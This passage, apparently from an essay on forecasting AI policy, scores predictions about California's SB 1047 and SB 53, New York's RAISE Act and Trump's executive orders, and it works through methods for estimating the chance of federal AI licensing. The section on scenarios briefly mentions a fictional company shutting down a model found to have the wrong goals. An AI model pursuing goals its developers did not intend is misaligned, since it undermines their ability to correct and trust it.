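which is far better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Some of the 13 weren't trivial. AB 2013 makes developers publish the sources of their training data, and Mowshowitz thought this could expose them to copyright claims. A forecaster who assumed that Newsom would veto anything inconvenient for AI companies would have been wrong about it.

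### What the veto led people to expect

Several people used Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to predict what he would do next, and most of these predictions did poorly. A trader commented on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* that powerful interests would get the next bill vetoed too. The analyst Samuel Hammond instead predicted that California's next attempt would be far worse for the industry, and another commentator thought SB 1047 would come back stronger than its opponents wanted.

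Mowshowitz thought Newsom would turn to rules about particular uses of AI instead of rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. His evidence was that Newsom had called for attention to how people use a system in his veto message, and had chosen Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who opposed SB 1047, as one of three expert advisers. Mowshowitz also listed ways Newsom might still change his mind, but did not say how likely any of them was.

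The advisers' report mostly repeated the policies that Newsom had just vetoed, except for legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then turned the recommendations into SB 53. One Manifold trader, who had read the veto message better than most, thought Newsom had picked the three advisers to satisfy three groups and had written the message to please both camps. If so, neither the message nor Li's appointment revealed much about the next law.

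### The signing of SB 53

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety policies, and it protects employees who report dangers. By early September 2025, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits and raised the annual revenue threshold for coverage from $100 million to $500 million.

Transformer gave reasons why Newsom might sign or veto the bill. In favor of signing, he had commissioned the report behind it, most of his Democratic constituents didn't trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and his wife publicly supported regulation. As for a veto, Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry." OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed up to European or federal ones, and investors had set up political funds to fight AI regulation.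 But companies were objecting more quietly than the year before, mostly in Wiener's office.

Ball told Transformer that he had "roughly 75% confidence" that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the earlier veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). Ball's forecast scores 0.06. The forecast depended on the date as well as the decision, because Newsom had until mid-October to act. If he had signed two days later, Ball would have scored 0.56, even though he had understood the governor just as well.

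Ball's forecast deserves more weight than his remark about the 2024 veto, because he put a number on it in advance. It was also more accurate than the only market whose prices seem to survive. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was at 51% in late January, 47% in early June and 52% later that summer. The Brier scores for these prices are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.23, close to the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. The contract covered any new California law focused on AI safety, so its price should have been at least as high as that of a contract on SB 53 alone.

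However, only ten people had traded by January, 13 by the time of the last of these prices, and 17 by the time the market settled in October. A price that stays near 50% for eight months with so few traders mostly shows that nobody bothered to correct it. The Center for AI Safety came closer, writing that SB 53 seemed more likely to be signed than SB 1047. Since SB 1047 had been at 20% before its veto, this could have meant anything from 30% to 90%.

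A forecast that used only the base rate, Newsom's signing of 86% of bills, would have scored 0.02 on SB 53, the best of all. But it would have averaged 0.38 across both bills, while the scores for Polymarket's 20% on SB 1047 and Ball's 75% on SB 53 average 0.05. Knowing something about each bill helped a great deal here, although this comparison picks the two best-placed forecasts after the fact.

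### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like California's SB 53, it requires leading AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, including maximum fines of $30 million rather than $1 million and a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days for reporting most incidents.

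Forecasting whether a governor will sign a bill involves different rules in New York than in California. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an appeal to New York residents from December 2025, explains that the legislature by custom sends a bill to the governor only when she asks for it. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, and if she does nothing the bill dies, whereas SB 1047 would have become law in California if the governor had done nothing. Governor Kathy Hochul could also negotiate changes, known as chapter amendments, with the sponsors after the legislature had voted.

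Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt had no contract on the bill as of December 8. The available numbers come from Manifold and from Good Judgment Open, a free site where anyone can enter a forecast.

| Date | Forecast | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Manifold, six traders | 59% | 0.17 |
| December 8 | Two Manifold markets | 80% | 0.04 |
| Between December 11 and 19 | Manifold, first market | 43% | 0.32 |
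| December 16 | Manifold, second market | 49% | 0.26 |
| Day unknown | Good Judgment Open, before a jump | 31% | 0.47 |
| A day later | Good Judgment Open, after the jump | 59% | 0.17 |

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Traders were therefore more accurate eleven days before the signing than in the final week.

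Accurate news misled them. On December 11, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had sent back a heavily edited version of the bill with weaker rules on disclosing catastrophic risks. A governor may rewrite a bill because she wants a version she can sign, just as she may threaten a veto as a counter-offer. But talks over a rewrite can also fail, and under New York's rules that would have killed the bill.

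Part of the fall came from the market's resolution rules rather than from anything Hochul did. On December 11, the creator of Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* announced that the market would not count the bill as law if its text became nearly identical to SB 53. Traders then had to predict both whether she would sign and how much of the original text would survive. A trader who saw a 90% chance of a signature, and a 48% chance that a signed version would count, should have paid 43 cents, which was the price.

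The second market suggests that the first market's wording doesn't explain everything. In Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, traders bet only on whether Hochul would sign by the end of the year, and the rules included a note that the bill might change. The probability still fell from about 80% to 49%, so traders must also have doubted that she would sign in time, or suspected that this market wouldn't count a rewritten bill either.

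A third cause was habit. In the Manifold comments on the second market, traders asked whether a drop in the price reflected news. The person who had caused it replied that he was lowering prices in inactive markets because the year was about to end, and that he didn't know the details. Another trader bought "yes" and explained that Hochul would probably decide around Christmas.

Lowering the price as time passes makes sense for a contract on a military strike, but not for one on a controversial bill in New York. Governors there usually leave such bills until the end of the year, so inaction in October or November is almost no evidence about the result. If a trader gives the bill an 80% chance in September and expects a decision in late December, the price should still be 80% in early December.

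The crowd forecast in Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) moved most sharply, rising nearly 28 points in 24 hours, from about 31% to 59%. The question ran from November 28 to February 7, which gave Hochul more time than either Manifold market did and should have made the forecast higher. Without the date of the jump, nobody can tell whether the forecasters anticipated the signature or reacted to its announcement, though such a large change in one day usually means that many people have read the same news.

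### What would she sign?

An 80% forecast was a good answer to whether Governor Hochul would sign some version of the RAISE Act. An AI company preparing for the law also needed to know what that version would contain, such as whether its fines would match California's or be much larger. *Consider calling the NY governor* recognized this. After about 20 hours of research, its author accepted the market's 80% for passage but had "no idea" what probability to give to major amendments.

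Even the base rate for Hochul's amendments was uncertain. One source said that she had amended one bill in seven, while Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said one in three. Nobody had counted how many of these amendments were substantial. The author estimated that a proper count would take about a week, partly because it would require a separate search for amendments to each of the 268 bills signed in December 2024.

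The public clues were mixed. In September, Hochul said that it was hard when states had different rules, but also that many companies should be adopting such controls themselves. In October, Bores held a fundraiser for her that raised $250,000, while the head of a technology trade group asked her to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53. On December 2, Bores said he expected talks about amendments within weeks. Anyone reading these statements could have guessed that she would sign a version closer to SB 53, and she broadly did. According to an Axios report quoted on Manifold, lobbyists won changes that made the bill more like SB 53, while the sponsors secured stronger rules on reporting safety incidents.

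The first market stayed open for three weeks after the signing because the result was ambiguous. Its creator thought the two versions of the bill had little in common, sold their own position to avoid a conflict of interest, and waited for the final text. They then gave both texts to two language models, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and asked whether this was still the same bill. Both answered yes, and the market settled on January 9. The last price was 90%, and the remaining doubt was about how the market would be judged, since Hochul's decision was already known.

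### The order against state AI laws

On the day Axios reported Hochul's rewrite, President Trump signed an executive order against state laws like hers. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the order's target as a "patchwork" of state rules. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft had leaked on November 20 and was apparently put on hold while Congress tried again to block such laws itself, and failed. On December 8, Trump announced on social media that he would sign an order creating "one rule" for the country, as Route Fifty's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported. He signed it three days later.

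There seems to have been no market on whether Trump would sign the executive order. The closest was a Manifold question about whether federal law would override state AI rules. On November 19, its creator ruled that an executive order wouldn't count because it isn't a law. Traders therefore couldn't use that market to bet on the signing, and anyone who read its price as a forecast of federal action against state laws would have overlooked the possibility of an order.

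One early forecast came from the 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, which predicted that Trump would issue an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation. The report identified the right person and the right instrument, which is impressive for an action that needed nobody else's approval. It gave no probability, so the prediction cannot be given a Brier score.

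It's also hard to say whether the prediction came true. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court rather than trying to nullify them directly, so it may not amount to a ban. Judges would have to decide whether it is unconstitutional. Manifold's *SOAI#10* lets people bet on how the report will grade its own prediction, and months after the signing the price was still only 82%. As with the RAISE Act, the decision was public, and traders were betting on how someone would interpret the wording.

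A forecaster without a market could have started from Trump's record. He did 28% of the things in Silverman and O'Brien's count and carried out about a quarter of his tariff threats. Using either rate as the forecast after the draft leaked would have led to a score above 0.5. There were reasons to forecast a higher probability. Governments facing tariff threats could offer Trump concessions, but no state had much to offer him in exchange for dropping this order. The order had also already been drafted. The pause was a reason for caution, because the draft might have been meant to pressure Congress, but it could no longer serve that purpose once Congress had failed to act.

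The forecast was easy after December 8, but three days' notice was of little use to a state legislator. The order also makes the forecasting record on the RAISE Act harder to interpret. Hochul's rewrite and Trump's signature became news on the same day, so the Manifold prices may have fallen both because traders doubted the negotiations and because they feared the order would influence her. Under the first market's rules, a federal override of the law wouldn't affect the result, but the order could still affect her decision. Bores later said that the sponsors had defeated an attempt by Trump to stop the bill.

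### How much a few cases can show

Three of these forecasts are similar enough to average: Manifold's 77% for the veto of SB 1047, Ball's 75% for SB 53 and Manifold's 80% for the RAISE Act. All three outcomes happened, and the average Brier score was 0.05. Replacing the RAISE Act forecast with the price of 49% from three days before Hochul signed raises the average to 0.13, so changing the date for one bill more than doubles the measured error.

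Calibration is even harder to judge. If the three probabilities were exactly right, all three events would happen

0.77 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 46%

of the time. If the true chance was only 60% each time, all three would still happen 22% of the time, and if it was 95%, they would do so 86% of the time. The results are compatible with forecasters who were too confident, too cautious or about right. It would take around 50 independent decisions to distinguish reliably between forecasts that come true 77% of the time and ones that come true 60% of the time.

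These decisions weren't independent, either. Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto of SB 1047, and Hochul then edited the RAISE Act to look more like SB 53. The same people also forecast several of the bills. All three decisions were among the easier ones to forecast, because the bills had a public text and a legal deadline. We can learn little from them about choices made inside AI companies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, outsiders had no draft or deadline to go by, and he was back within five days.

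A single case can still show that a particular mistake is possible. Traders in the RAISE Act market lost accuracy because of a rule about what counted as the same bill. Question writers can avoid this problem by asking separately about the signature and the contents. The prices on SB 1047 show that a governor's remark can improve a forecast 12 days before his decision. Most of the useful news about running mates arrived closer to the decision. We would need a longer list of bills to learn how often governors give such hints.

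## How should one forecast an AI governance outcome that turns on a few people?

Many larger questions in AI governance lack the public text and legal deadline that helped forecasters of the state bills. One example is whether the United States government will adopt a binding licensing rule for advanced AI within three years. A forecaster can still estimate the probability in steps. The numbers in the worked example are invented to show the method, except where a source is named.

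### Defining the outcome

The answer to this question could depend on its wording. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful AI models. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, the order sets up a voluntary 30-day window before a model's release and explicitly prohibits mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it de facto licensing, and on that reading licensing has already arrived.

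A stricter definition avoids the dispute. Under it, the answer is "yes" if, by December 2029, a federal law or regulation forbids companies to release AI models above a set level of capability without the government's approval. Just Security points out that a president can't lawfully impose such a rule without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The forecast therefore has to cover Congress as well as the president.

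### A base rate

Ideally, the forecaster would list past proposals to license a new technology and count how many became binding within three years. Nobody seems to have published such a count. If she found 40 proposals and 6 had become binding, the base rate would be 15%. The rate would depend on which proposals she included, since those made after a deadly accident probably became binding more often.

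Earlier forecasts offer a rough check. In May 2023, the day after OpenAI's Sam Altman called in Washington for licensing, Metaculus opened *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), a question about whether this would happen before 2026. Forecasters gave it a 10% chance in October 2024. Traders on Manifold's identically titled copy still gave it 21% in June 2025, with half a year left. Neither the US nor California adopted such a rule in time, so the Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.04.

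The two sites also differ about the next few years. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) shows a 10% chance that the government will be able to veto the deployment of advanced AI before 2028. Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* stood at 44% in April 2026, also for 2028. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the first question is about deploying models and the second about developing them. Only about 20 people contributed to each forecast. Manifold's traders guessed too high last time, so 15% seems a more sensible starting point than 44%.

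### What officials have said

The forecaster can account for public statements by multiplying the base-rate odds. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Halving those odds because Trump's order prohibits licensing is right if presidents who later accept licensing are half as likely to have signed such an order as presidents who never accept it.

A president's own written position deserves more weight than his advisers' remarks, as the record of veto threats suggests. But Trump has already shifted on AI. On his first day in office, he set out to free the industry from constraints, and 15 months later his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). His objections can also change a policy within weeks. The White House pulled an earlier draft of its AI executive order on May 21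 after he reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That draft would reportedly have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release.

On September 29, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, Trump said he and company leaders had signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These statements mostly repeat the position in the June order, so they add little evidence and don't justify halving the odds again for each, which would cut the forecast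 to about 2%.

Other evidence points toward binding rules. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, so the draft may change a great deal. Suppose the forecaster raises the odds by a quarter for it:

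0.18 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.11

These odds correspond to a probability of about 10%.

### A chance per month

The 10% applies only to a three-year deadline. To get a figure for other deadlines, she can assume that the rule has the same small chance of arriving in every month in which it hasn't arrived yet. If h is that monthly chance and n the number of months, the chance that it arrives in time is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

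For P to be 10% after 36 months, h has to be about 0.29%. The table compares this with a much likelier event.

| Deadline | 0.29% a month | 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 22% |
| 2 years | 7% | 38% |
| 3 years | 10% | 52% |
| 5 years | 16% | 70% |
| 10 years | 30% | 91% |

Two people who agree that an event has a 2% chance of happening each month could still give it probabilities of 22% and 70%, if one is forecasting over one year and the other over five.

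The formula can also expose forecasts that contradict each other. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is about a law with safety requirements for AI models. With only four traders, it showed a 69% chance of such a law before 2029 but 66% before 2030. These can't both be right, because any law in force before 2029 also counts for the later date.

Assuming a constant monthly chance works better for a sudden order than for a law, which has to pass through Congress in public. If Metaculus forecasters had kept the same monthly chance after October 2024, they would have given licensing about 1.4% with two months left, but they gave it 0.1%, presumably because no bill was close to passing. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that many forecasts in an annual contest amounted to a "linear interpolation from base rate to zero."

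### Who will be in office

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he will be president for about 26 of the 36 months. At 0.29% a month, the chance of a licensing rule in that time is about 7%. For the other ten months, the forecaster has to average over the people who might succeed him:

P = Σ P(person in office) × P(acts, given that person)

Suppose she sorts the possible presidents by their position on licensing. "Acts" here means that Congress passes the rule and the president accepts it, or that the president imposes it under an existing statute.

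| Next president (invented) | Chance of taking office | Chance of a rule within ten months | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Trump's policy | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Campaigned for licensing | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Has no fixed position | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.1% |

The chance that neither Trump nor his successor adopts a rule is 0.93 × 0.91, or about 84%, so her forecast is 16%. She would have stayed at 10% if she had considered only the most likely kind of successor, and most of the difference comes from a kind who probably won't be elected.

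Extending the deadline by a year would raise the forecast from 16% to about 24%, because all 12 extra months fall under the new president. If the forecast used Trump's monthly chance throughout, the extra year would add only three percentage points.

The forecaster can also see which guess affects the result most by changing one at a time. If she raises the chance of a pro-licensing president from 30% to 50%, and lowers the chance of one who keeps Trump's policy by the same amount, the result rises to 19%. If she instead doubles the base rate to 30%, it rises to about 25%. Another day spent looking for comparable proposals would therefore probably help her more than a day spent studying the candidates.

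### Five decisions, one person

Suppose a forecaster uses this method on five possible AI policies, such as licensing, testing rules and export controls, and gives each a 50% chance of being adopted. The same president decides all five, and he will adopt every one if he turns toward regulation and none otherwise.

| What happens | If the decisions were independent | If they happen together or not at all |
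|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 3% | 50% |
| One to four | 94% | 0% |
| All five | 3% | 50% |

On average, two and a half decisions happen in both columns, but the risks are very different. A foundation might fund five projects, each useful only if a different one of the decisions happens. If the decisions are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one project proves useful. If one president determines all five, the chance is 50%, the same as with a single project. If the foundation then replaces one of the five with a project that is useful when the president refuses to regulate, at least one project is certain to be useful.

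Shared causes also distort a forecaster's record. Suppose five decisions are each equally likely to go either way, and someone guesses "yes" to all of them. If the decisions are independent, that person has a 3% chance of a perfect score, so getting one would suggest skill. If the decisions all go the same way, the chance is 50%. If one forecaster says 70% to every question and another says 30%, a single choice by the president then determines which of them averages a Brier score of 0.09 and which averages 0.49.

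Real decisions usually fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then for estimating an average, n decisions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five decisions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

On two questions of this kind, Manifold listed an 82% chance that the United States would require testing of advanced AI models by 2028 and a 75% chance of export controls on AI software. Multiplying them gives a 62% chance of both, but that assumes the outcomes are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of both could be anywhere from 57% to 75%. The problem extends beyond AI. Asterisk counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes and found that betting on the Trump administration's changeable policies dominated them. A trader's record from those years may therefore mostly show how well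 the trader predicted Trump.

### Scenarios that assume a decision

A forecaster can handle a shared cause by assuming that a leader chooses one course and working out what would follow. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the development of superhuman AI, does this. In one of its two endings, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, and a committee of company leaders and government officials controls the resulting superintelligence.

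The story doesn't give a probability for each of these choices. A chain of decisions is less likely than any single decision in it. If four decisions each have a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 24% chance.

Writers can show how much depends on a decision by changing it in the story. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) begins from the same story but gives the leading company two rivals only a month behind. It also revisits the company's decision to shut down a model found to have the wrong goals. Comparing the stories shows which decisions matter, but not how likely they are.

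Scenarios can also reach the people they describe. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026, the group behind *AI 2027* proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, which would require officials and company leaders to agree. If the scenario's warning persuades them, it would be unfair to score the scenario as a failed prediction.

### What expert panels forecast

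The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. These figures imply a chance of about 1.7% a month between 2028 and 2030 and 1.4% a month between 2030 and 2034, which is close to a constant rate.

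The question combines three governments. If all three were equally likely to act and did so independently, each would have only about a 21% chance of acting by 2030. The question's wording also mattered. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Rivals and customers might well call that a restriction, but it didn't count because the models were already public.

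For some of its questions, the institute asks for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, do the same for economic growth and employment. They also ask how six policies would affect the economy, but not which politicians would adopt them. Experts in that study disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it would advance. A similar study of AI policy could test whether forecasters disagree mainly about who will govern or about what those people would do.

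*A major flaw* (2025) criticizes how the institute obtained the probabilities of its progress scenarios in an earlier survey. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress, then reported the answers as probabilities. But a panelist can be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid progress" without believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The difference matters when these numbers are used as weights in an average over scenarios.

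A workshop described in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* came closer to forecasting a few people's decision. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the probability that a project led by the American government would be the first to build a specified level of very advanced AI, assuming that it was first built in the United States by 2035. "Led" meant that the government decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with 28% among forecasters and 40% among experts. Participants were very unsure, and their 90% ranges ran on average from 11% to 61%.

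That forecast depends on where the technology appears, not on who is president. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, built policy forecasts around four scenarios for 2030, but the scenarios differed in AI's impact. Nobody seems to have published forecasts of AI policy under each likely president, although the organizers of any of these panels could ask for them by adding one question.

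### Are rough odds good enough to plan on?

When forecast ranges are as wide as 11% to 61%, some researchers would rather prepare for several outcomes. Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offers five scenarios for advanced AI "rather than predicting a single outcome," so that officials can test whether a policy would hold up in all of them. Prediction markets currently offer little alternative. A former Metaculus employee writes in Asterisk that existing markets on AI are too poor to help anyone choose a regulation, and that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts with "minimal institutional impact." Good forecasts could still be useful to people who read them, so their neglect is a reason to present them better.

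Whether rough odds help depends on what the preparation costs. Suppose an AI company would lose $10 million from delays if a licensing rule caught it unprepared, and could avoid the loss by spending money now. Spending is worthwhile on average if

probability > cost / loss avoided

If preparing costs $500,000, the company should do it at any probability above 5%. If it costs $7 million, the probability has to exceed 70%. A forecast of 11% to 61% is enough to decide both cases, because the whole range is above 5% and below 70%. If preparing costs $2 million, the threshold is 20%, and the range is too wide to settle the decision.

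Preparing for every scenario also implies probabilities, even if nobody states them. A ministry that divides its budget equally among five scenarios acts much as if each had a 20% chance and were equally harmful to ignore. The case for doing without a forecast is strongest when one policy works well in every scenario, because then the probabilities don't matter. But there is often no such policy when the choice is between complying with a license and never needing one.

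Forecasters can combine the two approaches by looking for early signs of each scenario. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote three scenarios about AI and US-China relations. It then asked the roughly 1,000 members of its forecasting site about measurable signs of them, such as the level of trade between the countries, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020).

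For the licensing rule, a useful sign would be a vote by a congressional committee. Suppose the forecaster sees a 20% chance that a committee approves a licensing bill by the end of 2027. If it does, she will put the chance of a rule by December 2029 at 40%, and if it doesn't, at 10%. These numbers fit her current forecast, because

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 16%

The company with the $2 million plan needs more than 20%, so it should wait and spend the money if the committee approves the bill, provided two years would still be enough time to prepare.
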